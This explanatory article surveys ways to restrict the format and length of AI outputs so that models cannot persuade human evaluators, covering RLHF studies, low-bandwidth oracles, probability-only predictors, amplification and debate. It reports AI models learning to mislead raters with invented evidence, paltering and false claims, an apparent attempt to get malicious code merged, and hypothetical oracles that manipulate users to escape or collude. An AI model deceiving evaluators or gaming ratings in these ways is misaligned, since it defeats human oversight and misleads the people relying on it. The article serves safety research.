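# Restricting the format and length of AI outputs to limit persuasion of human evaluators

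## What does it mean to restrict what a model can show its evaluators?

Developers shape the behaviour of a language model, a program that writes text, partly by having people rate its answers and then training it to write answers that earn higher ratings. An output restriction is a rule that limits what the model can show those people, such as a word limit or a list from which it must pick one answer. AI safety researchers are interested in these rules because the way an answer is written can fool the person rating it, and a model that can write very little has fewer ways to make a wrong answer look right.

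An evaluator here is any person or model whose judgement of an answer helps to train or approve an AI system. Often the evaluator is a second model used in place of a person.

### From a rating to a training signal

Preference training, which researchers usually call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), typically starts with evaluators comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers evaluators will prefer. The reward model scores new answers from the main model, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons.

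Suppose an evaluator prefers an answer because it contains a precise-looking statistic that the model made up, and the evaluator has no time to check it. One such mistake does little harm, but evaluators share the same shortcuts and lack of time, so they tend to make similar mistakes. The reward model then learns to give higher scores to answers with statistics, whether true or false, and the optimiser trains the model to produce more of them.

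Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward, R\*, measures what developers want, such as correctness as judged by experts with unlimited time. The human reward is the one a hurried evaluator gives. The optimiser directly raises only the training reward, which is a cheap automatic stand-in for the human reward.

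Exploitability is how much an answer's rating can rise without the answer becoming more correct or more useful. If R(a) is the evaluator's rating of an answer a and R\*(a) is its true quality, exploitability is the largest value of R(b) − R(a) over all pairs of permitted answers where b is no better than a, meaning R\*(b) ≤ R\*(a). It is zero if the evaluator always ranks answers by their true quality.

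The same idea separates informing from persuading. A passage informs the evaluator if it contains something that would have been different had the answer been wrong, such as a measurement the evaluator can repeat. It persuades, in the sense used here, if it would have supported a wrong answer equally well. Even true sentences can do this if the writer picks them to mislead. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) define persuasion similarly narrowly, counting only communication that misleads or manipulates. For tests with a known right answer, they propose a simpler measure that counts any attempt to discourage that answer as persuasion.

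### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In their reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

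Thirty-five evaluators from the freelance site Upwork judged answers in the reading task, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after preference training.

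The reading task used two reward models in turn, one built for that task and one built on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. In the programming task, a program earned the training reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
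|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators had not become lazy either, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, but they passed the tests that evaluators thought to write. The programming result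 matters for any plan to restrict prose, because the code misled evaluators without using persuasive prose.

Researchers dispute how much of this would arise from ordinary preference training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story that the answers were about. The model being trained received only a fragment, which GPT-4o estimated was too short to determine the answer in 88.6% of training cases. Because the model lacked the information to answer correctly in those cases, training could only teach it to sound correct.

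Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version of the reading task that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% during training. When they restored the truncation but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They tested only this one setting and did not repeat the human study. In a reply that Chandna and colleagues printed with their critique, Wen and colleagues defended the design by arguing that truncation is common in training software and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either.

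The human measurements still record what hurried people accepted from these particular models. They are poor evidence of how large the effect would be in a well-built pipeline, at least for the reading task. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the programming result.

### What the misleading answers contain

To restrict persuasion, a developer needs to know what it consists of. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted four kinds of misleading language before and after preference training. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true.

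Their main test is a simulated shop. The assistant sees the features of three products, while the customer sees only prices and asks about one feature. The trained models came from the group's earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the ratings in place of people. The customer's true utility was −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. As training went on, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, which is what exploitability looks like in practice.

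*Machine Bullshit* adds the breakdown by kind of language, in the shop and on two other benchmarks. One is BullshitEval, which has 2,400 scenarios for 100 assistant roles, and the other is a set of political questions. The last column gives the estimated change in the buyer's utility when an answer contains that kind of language and the other three kinds stay fixed.

| Kind of language | Shop | BullshitEval | Political questions | Effect on utility, before → after training |
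|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric: fluent phrases without substance | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% | 0.11 → 0.08 |
| Weasel words: vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% | −0.15 → 0.04 |
| Paltering: true statements that mislead by omission | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% | −0.49 → −0.89 |
| Unverified claims: assertions without support | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% | −0.58 → −0.53 |

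A ban on flowery language would therefore have removed language that did buyers no measurable harm and left paltering, which harmed them most. Such a ban also needs a workable definition, and human annotators hardly agreed on what to flag (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Liang and colleagues used a language model to apply the labels at scale, and it matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases.

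Outright false claims also became more common. When the assistant's data did not list the feature, one of the two models claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the data showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model seems to have retained the information but stopped reporting it. Liang and colleagues compared the probability that the model gave to a statement in a multiple-choice question with the claim it made to the customer. Their index of indifference, 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the two, rose by 0.285. This is mildly encouraging for output restrictions, because a tighter format can draw out an honest answer only if the model has one.

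An alternative to restriction is to show evaluators more. An evaluator rating a shopping assistant must guess how a purchase will turn out, and the assistant's words influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang et al.) simulated the outcome of the purchase and showed it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. True utility then rose along with satisfaction.

### Approval outside training

People also judge AI output when they approve a code change or grant an agent new permissions. Levy and colleagues study AI communication that could sway such decisions and so weaken human control over the development, containment, oversight or governance of AI. They cite a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, tried and failed to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

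Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to assess five imagined scenarios, including one in which an engineer merges vulnerable code and another in which a research director drops a promising safety programme. On average, the researchers estimated that persuasion by a misaligned AI would raise the chance of the harmful decision by about 20 to 30 percentage points, but they disagreed widely about which scenario was riskiest. These estimates are a small group's guesses about hypothetical events, so they are useful mainly for deciding what to measure next. Levy and colleagues also list, but did not test, an output restriction in which the AI's messages are rewritten in neutral language before a person reads them.

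### Kinds of restriction

Output restrictions differ first in what they take away.

- A length cap limits the number of words. The model still decides what to spend them on.
- A template fixes the parts of an answer and their order, for example a verdict, a calculated value and a source. Any field that accepts free text leaves some room for persuasion.
- A closed answer list allows only a fixed set of answers, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "cannot tell". It also fixes the bandwidth, the number of different messages that can reach the evaluator.
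- A ban on rhetoric targets kinds of wording, such as emotional appeals or vague references to experts, at any length.
- An evidence-only rule admits quotations, data or measurements and excludes the model's explanation of them.
- A machine-checkable artifact is a formal proof, a program or a test result whose validity a computer can check. People still have to judge the specification, the precise statement of what the artifact is supposed to establish.

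Developers can combine these, and the choice among them leaves open how to make the model comply.

### Ways of enforcing a restriction

The strictest method, constrained decoding, restricts the output as the model generates it. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software excludes any token that would break a given grammar or template. This guarantees the answer's form but not its truth. The method works well for closed lists and templates, but it does little to prevent paltering, because a slanted selection of facts can fit the same grammar as a fair one.

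A developer can also let the model write freely and have a second program or a trusted model rewrite the answer before the evaluator sees it. If evaluators rate only the rewritten version, rhetorical flourishes that the rewriter removes can't raise the original model's rating, but slanted facts may remain in the rewrite.

The easiest method is to state the rule in the prompt, though the model can disobey it. In their repaired experiment, Chandna and colleagues told the model to stay within 300 words and to finish with a line naming answer A or B. Software compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified or unverified for the reward model. Nobody has tested how much these restrictions contributed to the repaired pipeline's better result.

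A penalty in training subtracts points from the model's rating in proportion to how much it breaks the rule. The model still gains by breaking the rule whenever doing so raises its rating by more than the penalty subtracts. It may also learn to avoid what the penalty measures while still doing what the rule was meant to prevent.

How a restriction is applied matters, even for a simple length cap. A hard cut-off can remove the answer itself. Early in Chandna and colleagues' training run, the model sometimes reached its token limit before giving a verdict. They also suspect that the 384-token limit on programs in the original experiment pushed the model towards dense code, which would have made errors harder for people to find.

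### One question in five formats

In an invented example, an engineer asks whether a steel beam, 4 metres long and supported at both ends, may carry a hoist that puts 20 kilonewtons on its midpoint. The design rules permit a bending stress of 160 megapascals (MPa). The load produces about 183 MPa in this beam, so the right answer is no. A model that has learned to please might write: "Yes. Experienced engineers routinely choose this robust profile for hoists. The steel yields only at 235 MPa, which leaves a comfortable margin." The yield figure is correct for this steel, but the relevant limit is the permitted 160 MPa. This mistaken "yes" would look different in each format.

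- **Fifteen-word cap.** "Yes. The steel yields at 235 MPa, well above the stress from this hoist." The experienced engineers are gone and the misleading comparison has survived.
- **Template.** "Verdict: safe. Stress: 183 MPa. Limit: 235 MPa." The error now sits in a field of its own, where an evaluator who knows the rules can spot it.
- **Closed list.** "Safe." The evaluator has nothing to be talked round by, and no clue to where the mistake lies. Someone has to work out the answer independently.
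- **Evidence only.** The model quotes the steel's data sheet, which gives the yield point, and leaves out the design rule with the lower limit. Every word is accurate. An evaluator who does not know that the rule exists will still approve the beam.
- **Machine-checkable artifact.** The model submits a short program that calculates the stress and compares it with the limit. If the engineer has fixed the limit at 160 MPa beforehand, the check fails and the wrong answer goes no further. If the model may set the limit itself, it can enter 235 and pass.

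## Why would a smaller set of possible answers be harder to exploit?

Exploitability is the largest undeserved gain available from any permitted answer. If a developer removes some answers and the evaluator rates the rest as before, exploitability can't rise. It falls only if the developer removed the answers that fooled the evaluator most. The evaluator's judgement may also change, though, because an answer of "safe" with no explanation gives them less information.

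### The low-bandwidth Oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) applied this idea to an Oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. They assumed that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises reward, and would earn the highest possible reward by escaping its confinement. They also assumed that at least one output, e, would manipulate its users into letting it out. Under these assumptions, an Oracle that can produce e will do so, whatever the users asked.

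Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle must pick its answer from a list, L, that leaves out e. The Oracle would still get a higher reward for e, so the safety comes entirely from the list. In the smallest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For longer answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and permitting only shorter ones, but they don't say how to make that estimate. In preference training, the counterpart of e is an answer that gets a top rating whether or not it is correct.

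The list and the reward together define the question. Suppose the Oracle picks from a list L of companies and its reward is (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the chosen company's share performance over the next week. The Oracle earns 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst, so the question is which company's shares will do best. For questions with no clear right answer, such as which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the Oracle's choice and a random project, then rewarding the Oracle for how much better its choice turned out. A person may still have to judge this, but they would be judging the projects' results rather than arguments for funding them.

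The reward must be episodic, meaning that it depends only on the next answer. An Oracle whose reward also depended on later answers could give a series of replies that are harmless individually but harmful together. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced the work, objected that this assumes a well-behaved AI. Armstrong replied that developers write the reward function, so they can make it episodic and train the Oracle accordingly. But an episodic reward doesn't guarantee what the trained system will pursue, because a system with a longer-term aim could behave the same way during training.

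Several Oracles can create the same problem even if each has an episodic reward. Suppose the users trust any of 32 messages (5 bits), but their question has 1,024 possible answers (10 bits). They could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest. Each half is on the safe list, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and one of them may be e. If the users can verify the first half, reward the first Oracle and shut it down before they start the second, the Oracles gain nothing by colluding. If the users can only judge the two halves together, each Oracle earns more by supplying its part of e than by answering the question.

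Users read the answers of a low-bandwidth Oracle, so an answer can also change the outcome it describes. Naming a share may push up its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving". If the list includes a blank answer ∅, o is the Oracle's output and R(o′) is the reward for answer o′, the condition is:

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)), with o′ ranging over L

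The left side is the answer with the highest expected reward if the Oracle stays silent, and the right side is the best answer if it replies. A weather forecast meets the condition because rain doesn't depend on what people have read. A share tip that thousands of investors follow may not meet it, even if the list of possible answers is short.

### How many messages can people check?

The people who write the list can leave e out only if they can recognise it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that they could do this by brute force if the set of inputs were small enough. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a cooperative agent stop cooperating, and asks how hard it would be to find one that works on a careful, well-briefed person.

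Christiano would feel fairly safe relying on a set of 10^8 inputs to contain no attack and fairly unsafe relying on 10^30, and he isn't sure where in between the danger begins. Ten people who each write a candidate every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produce about 2 million a year, so they would need 50 years to write 10^8 random candidates. He suspects that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random writing. If so, the same ten people could match those 50 years of work in somewhere between three weeks and five years. Checking 10^30 inputs at a billion a second would take about 30 trillion years.

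These figures are one researcher's hunches. If testers draw 10^8 messages at random from a much larger set and find no attack, they have shown only that attacks are rare. An optimiser can still find rare attacks during training, because it favours messages that earn high ratings instead of drawing at random. The argument is much stronger if there are at most 10^8 possible messages, because testers can then check them all. Even then, they must test each answer with the questions it might follow, since answering "safe" could be harmless for one beam but deadly for another.

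Length alone is a poor guide to whether a message could be an attack. Christiano proposed measuring a message's complexity as k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a person who picks messages at random, using any strategy that isn't actively malicious, would produce Q. With base-2 logarithms, a message that turns up once in 10^8 tries has a complexity of 26.6 bits, and one that turns up once in 10^30 tries has 99.7 bits. By this measure, a long but routine question can be simpler than a short, bizarre one.

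The measure also applies to a whole source of messages. If the source produces Q with probability η(Q), its complexity is the largest value of log(η(Q)/μ(Q)) over all messages. Roughly, this is the logarithm of how many random picks it takes to get one message like those from the source, so it measures how hard the source has searched. Christiano developed the measure for a scheme that splits tasks into inputs too simple to carry an attack. He was certain that this was not the right definition and hoped for a better one.

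### Counting the bits in a template

Suppose a template has three fields: a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", a confidence level from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and one of 20 reason codes. This template allows 2 × 11 × 20 = 440 messages, or about 8.8 bits. A team could read all 440 in an afternoon. An evaluator who compares two answers sees one of 440² = 193,600 possible pairs, still far fewer than 10^8.

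Adding a comment line of twelve words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 allows 1,000^12 = 10^36 different lines. Even if only one in a million makes sense, 10^30 remain, which adds 99.7 bits to the template's 8.8. Two freely chosen words are enough to pass Christiano's lower mark, since they bring the total to 4.4 × 10^8 messages.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems (2021)* gives one reason to worry about letting an oracle choose its own wording. An oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may word its answer in a way that helps make it true.

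Numeric answers can also hold more information than they appear to. A confidence level in whole percentages has 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, while a standard 32-bit number can take about a billion values between 0 and 1, or 30 bits. Rounding to whole percentages removes the extra capacity.

### How fast the largest error grows

A simple model, invented here for illustration and not taken from published work, shows how a shorter list of possible messages might help. Suppose the evaluator's rating of each message equals its true quality plus an independent error, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The largest error among N messages then averages at most σ√(2 ln N), a bound that falls as N does.

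To derive this, let M be the largest error and t any positive number. Then exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(t·M)] ≤ N·exp(t²σ²/2). The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of N positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ.

| Permitted messages | Bits | Largest error averages at most |
|---|---|---|
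| 2 | 1 | 1.2σ |
| 440 | 8.8 | 3.5σ |
| 10^8 | 26.6 | 6.1σ |
| 10^30 | 99.7 | 11.8σ |

Exploitability compares an answer the evaluator overrated with one they may have underrated, so on average it is at most twice the figure in the last column.

The limit grows with the square root of the number of bits, so cutting the number of possible messages from 10^30 to 10^8 only about halves the limit, even though just one message in 10^22 remains. If evaluators' errors behaved like this, being able to test every message would be a better reason to use a short list than the reduction in error.

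Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since an evaluator's shortcut, such as trusting statistics, inflates the rating of every message that appeals to it. The limit in the table still holds for correlated errors, because its derivation doesn't assume independence, but it no longer shows how much a shorter list helps. Suppose the messages fall into 1,000 kinds and all messages of a kind share the same error. The largest error then averages at most 3.7σ, whether the list has 10^8 messages or 10^30. Deleting messages helps only if it removes every message of some kind. A constant bias, such as a preference for hearing "yes", violates the assumption that errors average zero and can remain even when the list has only two messages.

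Errors may also be heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than a bell curve predicts. If the probability of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x², the largest of N errors grows roughly as √N, reaching about 10^4 for 10^8 messages and 10^15 for 10^30. Shortening the list of possible messages would help far more than in the Gaussian case, but any message that remained could still have an enormous error. A rating scale with a fixed maximum limits how wrong a rating can be, but it doesn't limit the damage when someone acts on that rating.

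### What a short list leaves open

Even a one-bit answer can cause a disaster if people act on it. If a model answers "safe" about an overloaded beam, an engineer may hang a hoist from it even though the model gave no argument. In *Contest*, a 2019 call for good questions to put to Oracles, Armstrong claimed only that a short list of possible answers restricts the potential for manipulation. A commenter described how an Oracle might still steer its users when the list consists of courses of action. If a hostile AI were about to emerge and would reward the Oracle, the Oracle could recommend against the one action that would stop that AI.

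The number of bits in an answer also doesn't measure its meaning. Choosing one of 20 reason codes takes 4.3 bits, but a code can remind the evaluator of a long argument they already find convincing. A million random bits would persuade nobody. So the people who write the codes have to examine what each one will bring to an evaluator's mind.

Limiting each message doesn't keep the total number of possible sequences small. Twelve answers in a row from the 440-message template allow about 5 × 10^31 sequences, more than Christiano's upper mark. Rewarding each answer separately reduces the incentive to build a case over time, though an evaluator who remembers earlier answers can still connect them. To keep the total small, developers would have to count everything one evaluator sees about a subject toward the limit, or bring in new evaluators.

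A person or program must check that the output obeys the restriction. A person who checks it is exposed to the messages that the restriction is meant to keep out. A program can't be persuaded, but it may have a flaw that a capable AI could exploit. Constrained decoding avoids much of this problem by blocking forbidden answers before anyone reads them, but safety then depends on the decoding software. Similarly, if people see only a proof checker's verdict, safety depends on the proof checker. Delays and refusals can also carry information unless developers standardise the timing and count a refusal as one of the permitted messages.

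### Answers that are only probabilities

A low-bandwidth Oracle still chooses its answer from a short list. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and his collaborators want to remove that choice too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* describes their design, Scientist AI, which receives a question X and a possible answer Y and returns only the probability of Y given X. One part of the system proposes theories that explain the data, and another averages over them to produce the probability.

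Training has a single best solution, the probability that follows from the data and a prior (a starting assumption that favours simpler theories). A system that reached this solution could not choose a number for its effect on the reader, but real training only approximates it. This guarantee also fails when the condition in a question contradicts the system's knowledge. If that condition has probability zero, calculating the conditional probability means dividing by zero, so the result is undefined and any answer satisfies the training objective.

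The project's more recent work is mainly theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. They group randomly initialised predictors by their score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. They argue that both are small because training never rewards a prediction for its consequences, and because the harms they consider require either many coordinated errors or very large ones.

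That excludes an honest mistake that does great damage and deliberate misuse by people. Whether R and C are small in a real system is an open question. The design also needs its training data labelled to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and Bengio and colleagues state requirements for this labelling but don't give a finished algorithm. Their system can also return the statements behind a probability as an explanation. This would help people audit the answer, but evaluators who read it would again be exposed to free text, which they would not see if they were given only a number.

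One practical advantage of probabilities over prose is that people can check them against one another without knowing the right answer. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven frontier models that had not received Scientist AI's training for the probability of an event and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities from which it could be calculated. For example, a model might estimate how likely a report is to be true, then how likely its source is to be careful, and then how likely the report is to be true given a careful source and given a careless one. By the law of total probability, the direct answer, P(X), should equal the sum of P(z)P(X | z) over every possible state z of the hidden factor, which in this example is whether the source is careful.

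The two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were off by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, with gaps of 0.27 to 0.35 in log-odds, or about 7 to 9 percentage points near 50%. In all seven models, larger gaps were associated with larger errors against the known answer, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. A large gap is therefore a useful warning of error, but a small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy, because false probabilities can be perfectly consistent.

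### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a forecaster restricted to exact, honest probabilities can have more than one to choose from if publishing the forecast changes how likely the event is. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules (2023)* calls a prediction a fixed point, or self-fulfilling, if it equals what the forecaster believes given that the prediction has been made. The paper shows that several ways of producing forecasts, including repeated gradient descent and prediction markets, lead to fixed points or to predictions close to them. When there are several fixed points, something else has to determine which one is reported.

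*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.1, the startup loses money and effort, and 0.1 becomes correct. If it announces 0.9, the startup attracts support and 0.9 becomes correct. An answer of 0.8 would also prove correct, though only precariously. Choosing among these three numbers takes less than two bits, yet the choice may decide whether the company survives.

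One remedy is to have the system predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when it hides its answer from people and an automatic process later scores it. They trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody saw the forecast, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 when people saw a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once published.

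*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also recommends such counterfactual questions. Heitzig objects that people who have read the answer know that the question's premise is false, so the answer describes a world they don't live in. Bengio and colleagues now let their predictor take the effects of publication into account. If several self-fulfilling answers exist, ordinary program code outside the predictor, instead of the predictor itself, selects one by rules that people can inspect.

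Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. It must be the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on the whole set or any part of it. For simple questions, under a mild assumption about how people react, a version that allows only intervals would report the range between the probability with no announcement and the value that repeated announcements would settle on. If the startup's chance were 0.3 with no announcement and repeated forecasts lowered it to 0.1, the oracle would report "0.1 to 0.3".

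That interval omits the self-fulfilling 0.9, so Heitzig also offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value but gives a vaguer answer. Both versions rely on the oracle to estimate honestly how people would react to each possible report. Both also need more bandwidth than a single probability. In whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible intervals, which take 12.3 bits, compared with 6.7 bits for one number. Yet the oracle has less freedom to choose among the intervals than it would among single numbers.

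## Can a hard question be judged in small pieces?

An evaluator who can receive only 10^8 different messages can't read a contract or a bridge design. Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, divides such a task among many evaluators who each see a small piece of it. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described the training procedure on the podcast AXRP (2021). First, a model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a larger task, hands parts of it to the model and combines the answers. A second model learns to imitate this team, and the cycle repeats until one model does the work of a hierarchy of people.

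The scheme protects the people in the tree from manipulation if they can keep dividing questions until every piece is simpler than the simplest possible attack, with complexity measured by Christiano's −log μ(Q).

A piece is simpler than the question it came from if many other questions could have produced it. "When did the bank fail?" could be part of a question about the Great Depression or about one family's savings. Christiano assumes that a person who picks messages at random would, half the time, pick a question and then one of its N sub-questions. If μ is the probability of picking a given message, a sub-question Q′ has a probability of at least Σμ(Q_i)/(2N), where the sum covers every question Q_i that contains it. So Q′ is simpler than its actual parent Q whenever μ(Q) is less than 1/(2N) of that sum. With 16 sub-questions the threshold is 1/32, so each piece must leave out about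 5 bits of information about the original.

### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

William Saunders, who worked on related experiments, noticed that descriptions of the proposal fitted two different kinds of evaluator. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, accepts requests in ordinary language and reads as much as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a small finite set, and the same limit applies to the answers assistants return. Such an overseer can forward material to another copy without looking at it.

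Saunders converted Christiano's range, from 10^8 inputs (fairly safe) to 10^30 (fairly unsafe), into more familiar units:

- 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image with 16 shades
- 5 to 20 arbitrary lowercase letters
- 2 to 7 arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000
- 10 to 38 words of typical English

The last figure looks too high. It implies about 2.6 bits per word, but Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter implies about 5 bits, which would allow only 5 to 20 words.

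With so few possible inputs, developers could record the person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a fixed table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. One advantage of a table as an evaluator is that no series of messages can wear it down. But people would have to work out in advance how to combine its answers into good reasoning. Saunders therefore described the low-bandwidth version as people making their reasoning explicit and the AI learning from that, which is harder than letting the AI learn from people as they work.

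Harmless-looking pieces can also combine into something harmful. Saunders gives the example of splitting "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best by those values?" The answer to the second question would be an action optimised for an imperfect description of the user, and no single overseer would have seen anything wrong. A high-bandwidth overseer could apply common sense to the whole problem, but one manipulated copy of that overseer could pass the same message on to the others.

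### From a photograph to a single pixel

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which a judge can decide which animal a photograph shows by looking at only one pixel. In this form of debate, two players, which would eventually be AI models, argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner. The example below follows the paper's, with an invented ending.

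1. Alice and Bob see the photograph, but the judge doesn't. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob says that it shows a dog.
2. Alice draws a small rectangle on the judge's blank screen and says that its centre is the cat's green eye.
3. Bob can't admit that it is an eye. He says that the dog is playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass.
4. Alice draws a thin rectangle around the spot and replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom.
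5. Bob insists that the top is green, so they now disagree about the colour of a single pixel. Alice reveals that pixel, which is brown, and the judge decides for her.

Each player may reveal only one pixel in the whole game. This restricts the players less than it seems to, because a player who doesn't reveal a pixel to refute a false claim about its colour has in effect conceded the claim. When people played the game informally, the honest player usually won. Christiano, who played three rounds of a similar game, thinks amplification could follow the same steps in reverse. Some overseers would report on pixels, others would use those reports to identify edges, and others would use the edges to identify ears, so the group could recognise a cat that none of its members had seen.

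Irving and colleagues wanted statements to be short partly for security. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous. A longer manipulation would take several turns, and the opponent could win by exposing it.

A judge may need to check only one line of argument, because a false claim about the whole implies a false claim about some part. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2^20, about a million, and how many of them lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong but the two halves add up to it, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. They split that half the same way, and after 20 halvings they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge does some addition and one primality test instead of about a million.

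In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge with limited time can decide. A judge who checks an answer without an opponent's help can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect players, debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that the judge needs to inspect only a few bits of the transcript, although the minimum grows at least in proportion to log n if the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

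### The experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested a simpler image game in which machines played every role. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from four or six randomly chosen non-blank pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

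| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar free to change digit | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages show how often the judge got the digit right. In the last column, an image counted as a success only if the honest player defeated all nine possible lies about it. Making the liar commit to a digit added 25.5 percentage points in the four-pixel game, while then allowing two more pixels added only 3.7. This is evidence that the rules of an exchange can matter more than its length.

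The setting favored the honest debater, though, because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but couldn't invent one. Both debaters also had full access to the judge and tried out 10,000 continuations before each move. The result therefore shows what near-perfect players can do with evidence that nobody can fake, and we can infer little from it about how people would judge prose.

The successful lies mostly involved 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that their own restriction caused this. Players could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so the honest player could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

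### Skills that don't come apart

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's work, objected that some human skills don't divide into pieces. Someone who has learned French from thousands of translated sentences may be unable to explain how they translate. They can use the skill only by reading the sentence they are translating.

Christiano accepts this loss. Under his proposal, no translator would see the whole sentence, so translations would get worse. After enough rounds of division, the system might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He hopes such a system could still learn to safely use outside help, including human translators. He considers it an open question whether enough of these limited overseers could together become arbitrarily capable.

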